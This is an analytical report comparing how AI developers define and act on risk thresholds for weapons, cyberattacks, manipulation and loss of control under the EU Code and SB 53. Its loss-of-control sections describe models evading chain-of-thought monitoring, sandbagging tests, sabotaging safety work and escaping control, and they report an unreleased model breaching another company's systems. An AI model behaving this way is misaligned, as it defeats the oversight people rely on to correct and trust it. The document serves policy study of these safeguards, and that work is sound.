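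Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes, while the others define theirs by abilities. It lists outcomes such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network or the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill, then assesses how far a model would "uniquely enable" the scenarios leading to them. One of its cyber outcomes is large-scale automated fraud, which none of the cyber thresholds at OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon or Google DeepMind specifically mentions. The Code requires tiers defined by capabilities, which would have put pressure on Meta's approach, but Meta did not sign. Version 1.1 of its framework is dated 14 July 2025, four days after the final Code. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted Meta among the companies with fuller frameworks, so the 2025 wording may no longer be in force.

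xAI's framework of August 2025 shows that a threshold can be precise and still fail the Code's requirement to describe a capability. xAI would accept a model for deployment if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on a benchmark about biology and chemistry. This number measures how often the model refuses. A brilliant model that refused 96% of the questions would pass, and an ignorant one that cheerfully attempted all of them would fail, though only the first could help anybody much if its safeguards broke.

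xAI had no threshold for cyberattacks. It relied on its ordinary refusal policy because outside testers had found its models weaker than a human professional. xAI has signed the Code's safety chapter, so it needed cyber tiers, as Anthropic did, and it too had published a fuller framework by July 2026.

### The changes by developer

The table shows each developer's last threshold wording before the rules beside its later wording. "Starting point" marks companies whose 2025 wording is the baseline for any later change.

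| Developer | Risk | Before the rules | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weapons | High and Critical | Tiers 2 and 3, in the same words | Renamed |
| OpenAI | Weapons | No level below High | Tier 1, minimal advantage or minor help to experts | New, with no safeguard of its own |
| OpenAI | Cyber | High | Tier 2, with uplift to small organisations added | Renamed and slightly narrowed |
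| OpenAI | Cyber | Critical | Tier 3, in the same words | Renamed |
| OpenAI | Cyber | No level below High | Tier 1, known methods and public information | New, with no safeguard of its own |
| Anthropic | Weapons | CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 | Compliance tiers for all CBRN; voluntary thresholds for chemical and biological weapons only | Voluntary policy narrowed; breadth kept in the compliance framework |
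| Anthropic | Cyber | Listed for investigation | Tiers in the compliance framework only | New |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons | CBRN uplift level 1 (September 2025) | The same level, with a tracked level below it | None at the critical level; new below it |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber | Cyber uplift level 1 (September 2025) | The same level | None |
| Microsoft | Both | Low, Medium, High and Critical | | Starting point |
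| Amazon | Both | One critical threshold for each risk | | Starting point |
| Meta | Both | Outcomes and scenarios | Fuller framework by July 2026 | Starting point |
| xAI | Weapons | Refusal rate on restricted questions | Fuller framework by July 2026 | Starting point |
| xAI | Cyber | No threshold | Fuller framework by July 2026 | Starting point |

The rules had the most effect where a developer lacked a threshold. Anthropic added one it had been missing, and Google DeepMind added a lower level, possibly in response to SB 53. OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept their existing thresholds nearly intact, and the only one that was reworded became slightly harder for a model to reach.

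### Tier numbers and levels of danger

The same number does not mean the same danger at different companies. At Google DeepMind, level 1 for weapons is the critical level. At OpenAI, a harmless model starts at Tier 1, and the nearest match to Google DeepMind's level 1 is Tier 2. Anthropic used the number 3 for roughly the same ability in May 2025. The three companies had fairly similar ideas about beginners and known weapons, although comparing them by number would suggest a large disagreement.

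This similarity is limited, and it predates the rules. Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Magic all had a threshold near the point where a model lets someone without specialist training make a weapon, but they drew the line at different stages of the work. OpenAI's Tier 2 requires only that the novice can create the threat, whereas Anthropic's CBRN-3 also required deployment, and Amazon requires production and deployment to be reliable. A model that helped a novice make a working sample, but no further, would reach OpenAI's tier and might miss the other two, so safeguards could start earlier under OpenAI's wording.

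The cyber thresholds are further apart. A hypothetical model could let a computer science graduate find unknown flaws in common business software and turn them into working attacks automatically. Each flaw would have taken a team of experts about a week to find. The model couldn't break into heavily defended systems, and the graduate would have to choose the targets.

This model crosses Amazon's only cyber threshold if the flaws are valuable enough. It reaches OpenAI's Tier 2, the middle tier, if a small group could afford to run it. Microsoft would probably rate it High, its second-highest grade. The model would not meet Meta's scenario for unknown flaws, which in 2025 required flaws that would take expert teams at least a month to find. Google DeepMind would have to estimate whether the expected harm was severe, so its assessors might disagree.

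The top levels also differ. OpenAI's Critical level, now Tier 3, requires a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal. Microsoft's Critical level can apply to a model that enables a skilled, well-funded human to do the same. Helping an expert is much easier than replacing one, so a model could reach Microsoft's Critical level some time before it reached OpenAI's.

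Even within one document, the same tier number means different things for different risks. OpenAI's Tier 2 for weapons is the point where a beginner might cause mass deaths, while its Tier 2 for cyber is the point where a small group might attack far more companies than before. Both are serious, but OpenAI has not shown that they are equally serious, and the document does not claim that they are. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with safeguards after it reached the top cyber level, but it does not follow that the public should be equally comfortable with a Tier 3 model for biological weapons.

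The thresholds could move further apart over time because developers measure their models against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, so their thresholds don't change as rival models improve. Amazon looks for uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools", and Meta considers what a model uniquely enables. If a freely downloadable model already taught beginners to make a known chemical weapon, a new model with the same ability would still reach OpenAI's Tier 2, but Amazon and Meta could reasonably conclude that such a model added nothing and leave it below their thresholds.

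## Loss of control and harmful manipulation

Most developers had thresholds for weapons before any law required them, so it is hard to tell how much the rules changed. Loss of control and harmful manipulation are better tests of the rules' effect because few developers already had thresholds for either. Manipulation is especially useful because the Code requires tiers for it and SB 53 doesn't cover it, so SB 53 can't be the reason a developer added a manipulation threshold after July 2025.

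### Which policies covered the two risks

In 2024, METR compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and described four threats that all three covered, none of which was manipulation. The four were biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running.

Of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025, only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's list manipulation as a risk. NVIDIA's has no capability thresholds, and Google DeepMind added its manipulation threshold in September 2025. None of the twelve companies had a published manipulation threshold in force when the final Code appeared.

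More policies touch on loss of control, some under different names. Naver and xAI use that term, while Magic lists autonomous replication and Microsoft lists "advanced autonomy". Google DeepMind covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. By February 2025, the company had also addressed deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies.

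Six of the twelve policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon, also cover automated AI research. This danger differs from loss of control because a company could automate much of its research and still be able to shut its models down. The two are related because the company would have fewer people checking what the models do.

| Developer | Manipulation before the final Code | Manipulation since | Loss of control before the final Code | Loss of control since |
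|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thresholds until April 2025, then none | A category with no published tiers | Thresholds for AI self-improvement only | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Google DeepMind | None | One exploratory level | Deceptive alignment and AI research | One tracked level, plus two critical levels for AI research |
| Anthropic | None | In the compliance framework by July 2026 | Automated AI research | Compliance tiers for sabotage and loss of control |
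| xAI | None | None listed in August 2025; fuller framework by July 2026 | Covered | Fuller framework by July 2026 |
| Meta | None | Fuller framework by July 2026 | None | Fuller framework by July 2026 |

### OpenAI drops persuasion

OpenAI once had detailed thresholds for manipulation, which it called persuasion. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) it was one of four tracked risks, and OpenAI graded a model by the best human persuasion it could match:

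- **Low:** a low-quality article.
- **Medium:** typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person.
- **High:** a "country-wide change agent".
- **Critical:** persuasion strong enough to make almost anyone act against their natural interest.

OpenAI based the scale on the cost of persuasion. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human work, but a model makes persuasion up to its own skill level almost free. OpenAI compared a Medium model to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce that a campaign or a gang of scammers could hire. It thought a High model could dramatically affect elections. The company could not release a model that was still High after safeguards, or continue developing one that was still Critical. It admitted that the levels were speculative.

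OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. It also stopped tracking nuclear and radiological threats, but it made those a research category and did not do the same for persuasion. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not meet its criteria, which rest on a specific definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would instead rely on its ban on using its products for political manipulation, its investigations of influence operations, and outside work such as standards for labelling the origin of content.

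OpenAI did not go through its five criteria one by one, but at least two of them are hard for persuasion to meet. A tracked risk must be able to cause severe harm, which OpenAI measures in casualties or economic damage, and a manipulated referendum could do great harm that neither measure captures. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, but influence campaigns take months and voters can later change their minds.

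OpenAI excluded persuasion because of how it had defined harm, and gave no evidence that its models were bad at persuading people. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported in its headline that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. This slightly overstates OpenAI's position, since the company still planned to handle the risk under other policies. But those policies have no level at which OpenAI must hold a model back.

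In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, objected to the removal of persuasion. He had considered it one of the best parts of the original framework, partly because other companies' frameworks lacked it. He also asked OpenAI's own model o3 to assess the company's explanation, which o3 called "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing". It recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

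### Manipulation returns without tiers

Thirteen months later, OpenAI brought manipulation back as one of the four risks in its compliance document. It still argued there that such risks may be best handled at the level of the whole system, and SB 53 gave it no reason to include them. The Code is by far the most likely cause of the change.

OpenAI's document has a table of three tiers for each of the other three risks, but only three sentences on manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and writes that "this risk tier is subject to further research", but it defines no tier. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has a nearly identical note, followed by a threshold.

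Measure 4.1 requires tiers for manipulation, so the published text doesn't meet OpenAI's obligations to the AI Office. This doesn't prove a breach, because the document is only a public summary of the framework that the AI Office receives, and its reference to "this risk tier" suggests that the longer version may include one.

OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, and that it is "still in the early stages" of working out how to assess manipulation. Measure 3.4 requires a signatory to make an estimate for every systemic risk it identifies. A table missing from the summary might appear in the full framework, but this statement is harder to explain by the summary's length because it describes OpenAI's practice. However, it dates from May 2026, before the AI Office could enforce the Code, and the Code accepts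 an estimate as rough as "moderate".

OpenAI also had a ready-made solution in its 2023 persuasion scale, which it could have copied just as it copied the High and Critical thresholds for weapons. That scale describes capabilities, compares them with human performance that researchers can test, and ends with a level that would be very hard for a model to reach. But restoring it would have meant restoring thresholds that OpenAI had recently argued against. It might also have created a legal risk, because the same document is OpenAI's binding framework in California, where a published manipulation tier could have become an enforceable promise about a risk that SB 53 doesn't mention.

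### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its manipulation level two months after the final Code, using the Code's term, "harmful manipulation". A model reaches the level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts", and if severe additional harm could reasonably be expected to result. The current version, from April 2026, keeps this wording and only raises the recommended security for the model's files, as it does for weapons and cyberattacks.

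This level is closer to meeting Measure 4.1 than anything OpenAI has published. It describes a capability, and Google DeepMind must approve a safety case before releasing a model at that level to the public. But it is doubtful that the level can be measured, because Google DeepMind does not list the high-stakes contexts or define a substantial change. If a chatbot moved voting intentions by three percentage points, one assessor could call that substantial and another could call it ordinary campaigning.

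The level also uses a different standard from OpenAI's old scale. A chatbot that is as persuasive as a skilled political canvasser and costs a few cents per conversation would rank at least Medium on OpenAI's 2023 scale, because it matches a capable human. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether the chatbot could cause severe harm in an election, which depends on how many voters it could reach and who would be using it. Even if OpenAI had restored its scale, the two companies' manipulation thresholds would have used different standards.

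Anthropic had no manipulation threshold before the Code. Since July 2026 it has covered the risk, but only in its compliance framework. xAI also committed to manipulation tiers by signing the Code's safety chapter. Meta did not sign, so no rule requires it to have such tiers.

### Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

OpenAI argues that developers should deal with many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, by monitoring how people use a model after release rather than by testing it beforehand. It doesn't develop the argument at length, but there is a reasonable case for it. Writing a persuasive leaflet for a vaccination campaign takes the same ability as writing one for a foreign propaganda operation. The propagandists can be identified by their conduct, such as running hundreds of accounts that appear to belong to unconnected citizens. A developer can see that conduct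 in its usage data but not in a pre-release test.

Google DeepMind accepts part of this reasoning but still set a capability level for manipulation. It advises against costlier security for models at that level because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself.

Mowshowitz agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but said this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". He pointed to the old Critical threshold, which covered a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. In 2023, OpenAI had described such a model as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets. Monitoring would be a poor defence, because the model could also persuade the staff who review its conversations.

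Monitoring also works only while the model runs on the developer's servers. If someone steals the weights, or the developer publishes them, the developer can no longer monitor the model's use for influence operations. The developer therefore has to measure how persuasive the model is before then to decide how well to guard it.

Developers can also test for manipulation. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a Google DeepMind representative said the company had developed new evaluations that included human participants. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) published a study that measures how well a model manipulates people ("efficacy") and how readily it tries to ("propensity").

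The researchers first record each participant's attitude. They then randomly assign participants to a comparison group without AI or to one of two groups in which a model steers them, explicitly in one and not explicitly in the other. Afterwards they measure attitudes again, give participants a chance to act on their views, and explain the experiment to them. They calculate the model's uplift by comparing the results with those of the group without AI. If 4% of people changed their minds without AI and 6% did after talking to the model, the uplift would be two percentage points.

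Such a result would let a developer rank its models, but it wouldn't be enough to determine whether one of them had reached Google DeepMind's level. A two-point shift would change 200 minds among 10,000 people and 200,000 among ten million, and the experiment can't determine how many people a propagandist would reach. Researchers also can't ethically try to talk volunteers into ruining themselves, so the most dangerous abilities are the hardest to test directly. OpenAI is right that testing alone can't predict the harm.

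This is still a weak argument for having no tier, because a developer can use both a tier and monitoring. For example, a developer could set a tier at the point where a model out-persuades professional campaigners in a controlled trial, and respond by monitoring political accounts more closely and requiring labels on the model's text. OpenAI's preferred safeguards would then start at a stated level of danger. The Code also doesn't let signatories drop the tiers for manipulation.

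### OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers

OpenAI published tiers for loss of control. Each tier combines how well a model works on its own with how well it can hide what it is doing, including in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers).

| Tier | Working alone | Deceiving and evading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably finishes complex tasks with several steps, but below expert level | Shows basic awareness of its situation when prompted; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
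| 2 | Roughly matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably escapes detection by various tests, including monitoring of its chain of thought |
| 3 | Outperforms the top human experts on most complex projects, and works alone for long periods | Hides so well that monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control |

OpenAI does not explain whether a model must have both abilities to reach a tier or only one, which is a problem when a model is much better at one than at the other. For example, a model might outperform leading experts on most projects but write out all its reasoning honestly and fail every test of concealment. If OpenAI requires both abilities, the model is too skilled for Tier 1 but not deceptive enough for Tier 2, so it fits neither. If one is enough, OpenAI would have to put the model in Tier 3 because of its skill alone, even though OpenAI's staff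 could see everything it was doing.

Tier 3 is also difficult to measure, because a model reaches it at the point where monitoring stops working. A developer can partly test for this by telling a model to hide something and checking whether the monitors notice. This kind of test suits one of OpenAI's Tier 2 examples, a model that can insert subtle flaws in software that survive expert review. But a model might deliberately do badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. To account for this, OpenAI's voluntary policy is to assume the highest score the model might have achieved. Its compliance document allows it to treat a threshold as reached when it can't rule that out, without having to prove that the model can escape detection.

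OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except for "risks related to AI self-improvement", but none of the three mentions self-improvement. The thresholds for it remain in the Preparedness Framework, where a model is High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineering assistant would have helped in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be OpenAI making an advance as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

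The new tiers differ from the old self-improvement thresholds, either of which a model could reach without hiding anything. They have more in common with long-range autonomy, sandbagging, and undermining safeguards, abilities that OpenAI had listed in 2025 only for further research. Long-range autonomy had been part of OpenAI's 2023 category of "model autonomy", whose Critical level included a model that could copy itself out of OpenAI's systems or support itself financially on the internet.

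In its compliance document, OpenAI therefore turned research topics into tiers, a substantive change in what it publishes. Either the Code or SB 53 could have prompted the change, since both cover loss of control.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic on misalignment

In September 2025, Google DeepMind published two "illustrative" levels for misalignment. A model reached Level 1 if it was aware enough of its situation, and good enough at evading basic oversight, that Google DeepMind could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It reached Level 2 if the company could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its reasoning. The company had no rule for deciding whether the risk at either level was acceptable.

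In April 2026, Level 1 became a Tracked Capability Level. Its wording stayed almost the same, but the required response became stricter. Google DeepMind now has to periodically assess the remaining risk from a model that reaches this level, including from high-risk uses inside the company, and add safeguards if internal use is too dangerous.

The same update removed Level 2. A model that escapes every form of monitoring now reaches the same level as one that escapes only basic oversight, unless it also accelerates AI research enough to reach one of the two critical levels. Six weeks later, OpenAI published a Tier 3, which depends on whether monitoring a model and its reasoning can still rule out that it is evading control. The two companies defined the most dangerous kind of model in almost the same way, but their levels for it were never in force at the same time.

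It is also unclear when a model reaches the level that Google DeepMind kept. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update by a GovAI staff member, calls the level's definition "notably vague" because the company doesn't name the tests it would use. The review also considers this level arguably the most important of the tracked levels to get right. The phrase "cannot rule out" at least errs on the side of caution, since a company that applies it honestly has to act even when it is unsure whether a model has reached the level.

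Anthropic approaches loss of control through the risk of AI sabotage. Its May 2025 policy covered only automated AI research in this area, but by December its compliance framework had tiers covering AI sabotage and loss of control together. Its current voluntary policy also has a threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings.

A model can commit sabotage without people losing control of it in the Code's sense. For example, it could secretly spoil a safety experiment while its developer could still switch it off. But sabotage could plausibly lead to loss of control, and the Code's third draft used a similar example, a model that poisons its successors' training data. OpenAI's Tier 2 example of hidden flaws in software is also sabotage. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are all worried about concealment, so their approaches are more similar in structure here than on manipulation,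 but they have no common level at which concealment becomes too dangerous.

### The cyber threshold as a substitute

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and later restored that work gradually. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

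These are safeguards against losing control of a model, but OpenAI did not connect them to its loss-of-control tiers. Instead, it cited the breach and evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. When OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached that level, it began monitoring all of the model's work with tools. It had previously required this only for certain training runs and tests.

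A cyber threshold makes sense in this role. OpenAI had warned in the Preparedness Framework that a model with both hacking skills and long-range autonomy could get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring, and so compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out in 2025 that a High rating for cyber probably triggered safeguards against a misaligned model, while a High rating for self-improvement triggered only security controls.

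OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers, by contrast, describe concealment and barely touch on hacking. A model that openly broke out of its test environment would show little of the stealth that Tiers 2 and 3 require. The tiers could therefore miss the kind of incident that led OpenAI to pause training.

OpenAI has since moved beyond both documents. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, most of which date back to 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes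 a starting point for shared safety standards and calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

If OpenAI makes the documentation a rule, its loss-of-control tiers will matter less, because the safeguards will begin with the training run whether or not a model has reached a tier. A limit on capability relative to people would be closer to a common threshold than anything in the Code, but the companies would first have to agree on how to measure it.

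## How a tier is judged to be reached and what follows

Two developers could agree on the wording of a tier and still disagree about whether a model had reached it. Suppose both used OpenAI's Tier 2 for weapons, which covers models that help novices create known biological or chemical threats. One might put a model in Tier 2 once it scored well on written questions about laboratory work. The other might wait for a trial in which novices did the work with and without the model's help. While the trial ran, the model would need stronger safeguards at one company but not the other. The Code sets the order of the steps between a test and a safeguard, and SB 53 specifies almost nothing about them, so each developer decides how much evidence is enough.

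### From a test score to a decision

A developer can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so it starts with proxies, which are safer, quicker tasks that use similar skills. OpenAI runs a set of proxy tests on each model its compliance framework covers before deploying it. It decides in advance which scores would indicate that a model may have reached a new tier, but the framework doesn't list them.

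A low score helps OpenAI rule a tier out, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it. OpenAI therefore also looks at evidence that takes longer to gather, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model and demanding tests by outside evaluators. Its staff then make what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment", based on all the evidence and how reliable each test was.

For example, OpenAI might decide that a score of 50% on a set of simulated network attacks indicates Tier 2 for cyber offence. If a model scored 45%, the staff couldn't assume it belonged in Tier 1, because OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. They would have to judge whether users could later add five points by finding better prompts or connecting the model to better tools. If the model scored 55%, they would have to judge whether the simulated networks were as well defended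 as real ones.

OpenAI then considers the risk that would remain with its safeguards in place, adds a safety margin, and decides whether that risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, it doesn't deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, it may approve the model for more development, internal use or release. It records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. Every six months it decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if, for instance, it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

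### Judgement behind "measurable thresholds"

OpenAI calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but it measures the proxies, and its staff judge whether a model has reached a tier. This may be enough to comply with the Code, which requires measurable tiers but doesn't define "measurable". OpenAI's description is still generous, because no published score would put a model in any tier.

Judgement does have an advantage over a fixed score, because a developer can check a result it distrusts. OpenAI did this when it built a new test after GPT-6 Astra's perfect result on ExploitBench. A rule based only on the first score would have reached the right conclusion about Astra, but it would have reached the same conclusion about a weaker model that had memorised the answers.

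The drawback is that two groups of experts could study the same results, place the model in different tiers, and both comply with OpenAI's framework. Even with every score, someone outside the company could not show that either group was wrong.

OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. This precaution leaves less room for lenient judgements. In August 2026 it led the company to pause some internal work on Astra weeks before concluding that the model was Critical.

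But OpenAI presents the precaution as an example of what it has done, which is weaker than a promise to do it every time. OpenAI also sets no standard for how sure it must be that a model is below the threshold. A team that required 99% confidence would treat many more models as dangerous than a team that required 80%.

Weak methods for analysing risk are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' frameworks in four areas. For risk analysis and evaluation, the median was 17% and the peer ceiling was 39%, the lowest ceiling of the four. The study suggests one possible explanation, which is that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing frontier AI risk may still be under development.

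### Safety margins in practice

The Code requires a safety margin but lets each signatory choose its size. OpenAI promises only "appropriate" margins. Anthropic once specified a number, when the 2023 first edition of its policy called for tests to flag a model while it was still about a sixfold scale-up away from the real threshold.

Anthropic dropped the numerical buffer in October 2024. According to its policy history page (Anthropic, 2026), the company had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The next edition of the policy called for informal estimates of how further scaling would change a model's results.

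In May 2025 Anthropic created a margin in a different way. It had decided to apply stronger protections to its next top model even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them, so that the protections would be ready before they became compulsory and it could start improving them early. A developer can create this kind of margin without knowing exactly how close a model is to a threshold, but only if the safeguards are not too burdensome to apply when they may be unnecessary. That becomes less likely at higher tiers.

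### xAI's numerical limits

xAI tried to put numbers directly into its framework. In a draft from February, xAI (2025) listed the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory work with viruses, with a threshold of "X%" and 15% as an example. The average expert virologist scored 22.1%. xAI said it would choose the final tests and thresholds in a later version. In December it still listed the virology test but had set no threshold for it.

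The version of xAI's framework dated 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, sets two limits for releasing a model (xAI, 2025). The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark, the same limit xAI used in August. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, which compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

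Numbers like these make a framework much easier to enforce. Anyone with the results can check whether a model passed, including an employee who suspects that the company has ignored its own rule. xAI stated that the framework complied with SB 53, so California could have treated releasing a model that answered 1 in 10 restricted questions as a breach.

The numbers were poor measures of danger, though. The biology limit applied to how often a model answered, and a developer can lower that rate with a filter without making the model less capable. The critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. A model could lie in 49% of MASK cases and pass, or answer every question honestly and still sabotage a safety test.

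Even a well-chosen threshold needs a margin for sampling error, and xAI stated none. If a model's true answer rate were 6%, a test with 100 questions would show a rate below 5% about 28% of the time by chance. A developer could reduce this risk by using more questions or a stricter pass mark, but xAI's framework required neither.

xAI tested for more risks than its limits covered. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, assesses the model's abilities in CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. The framework then in force had no limit for cybersecurity and did not list manipulation as a separate risk.

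xAI (2026) removed both numbers from the framework it put into effect on 30 June. The framework now covers the Code's four specified risks, and xAI says it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" and reaches "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The sentence about reviewing the tiers and adding safety margins is identical to one OpenAI published a month earlier, but xAI, unlike OpenAI, doesn't publish any tiers.

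xAI's new framework is closer to the Code, but the company removed the two promises that California could most easily have enforced. In June xAI wrote that frontier models running as agents can already give attackers "meaningful uplift" in developing exploits and running campaigns. Without published tiers, nobody outside xAI can tell whether it thinks Grok has reached a level that calls for stronger safeguards.

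### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic could deploy a model that was sufficiently far from the existing thresholds. If a model had passed one, Anthropic had to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and assess the model again before deploying it.

When Anthropic (2026) released the third version of the policy in February 2026, it wrote that it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It gave biology as an example. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

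Anthropic had the same trouble with automated AI research. Two weeks before the new policy, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for doing the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling out that capability was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, much as the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

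Anthropic had already applied the safeguards as a precaution in doubtful cases, as OpenAI later did with Astra. A rule that counted doubtful models as over the threshold would have dealt with the ambiguity, so ambiguity alone doesn't explain why Anthropic rewrote the policy. Anthropic says the doubt weakened its case to other companies and governments that they should act as well.

Cost is the more important reason. Anthropic had applied its ASL-3 safeguards on its own at reasonable expense, but thought that meeting the next levels might be impossible without help. It cited a RAND report that found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but said that this would undermine the policy's intent. GovAI reports a further justification, that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed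 when doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. A company is especially exposed to this incentive when it relies on judgement to decide which tier its models have reached.

### What replaced the old triggers

The latest edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It still has thresholds, but it separates what Anthropic plans to do at each one from what it recommends for the whole industry. For a model that could replace leading specialists in developing a new biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that the model won't significantly help even well-resourced attackers. Making that argument would probably require much stronger security. Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry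 recommendations unilaterally.

In each of its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic must discuss whether its models have crossed the thresholds, whether it meets the matching recommendations, and why the benefits justify the risks. The February report includes a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier developer. Crossing a threshold now mostly determines what Anthropic has to explain, whereas it used to determine whether the company could release a model.

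Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good. It also says it remains free to pause in other cases.

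GovAI thinks that dropping the broader pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. It still prefers the new policy to promises the company wouldn't keep, and notes that the old policy already had an escape clause. That assessment is fair if the policy is treated as a statement of intent, but the new version is weaker as a set of thresholds because readers can no longer assume that Anthropic must add a particular safeguard before proceeding once a threshold is crossed.

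The new threshold for automated research also shows why a number doesn't necessarily make a threshold measurable. A model is "highly capable" if it has crossed this threshold. That can happen if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, with automated research plausibly a major cause. In Anthropic's example, models normally improve ninefold in a year, counting both computing power and better algorithms. At double speed, they would make two years' progress in one and improve 81-fold.

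Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In April it clarified that the definition refers to the speed of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it addressed a case in which progress would slow to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. Anthropic wouldn't consider the threshold crossed in that case, because overall progress is no faster than before. Its staff therefore have to estimate how quickly AI would have advanced without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

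### The tiers Anthropic keeps for regulators

Anthropic published a compliance framework with a "tiered system for evaluating model capabilities" two months before it criticised pre-set capability levels. The two positions are less contradictory than they sound because Anthropic kept thresholds in the third version of its voluntary policy, and what it called "overly rigid" was a specific list of controls for future capability levels.

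By contrast, the Code says a signatory must outline in its framework the safeguards that each tier would require. Anthropic could probably satisfy this with a fairly general outline. Even so, it has kept tiers in the document that California can enforce and put its doubts about pre-set levels in the one it can change freely.

Anthropic tests its models against both its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and its compliance framework, and its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers tests relating to each. The difference between the two matters most for cyberattacks, because the voluntary policy has no cyber threshold. In a later system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber abilities of any models it had released. That finding could create an obligation only under the compliance tiers.

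### What each developer must do

The table compares what developers have publicly committed to do when a model reaches a tier or threshold.

| Developer and document | Tier or threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, voluntary policy | High | Adequate safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, voluntary policy | Critical | Adequate safeguards during development too |
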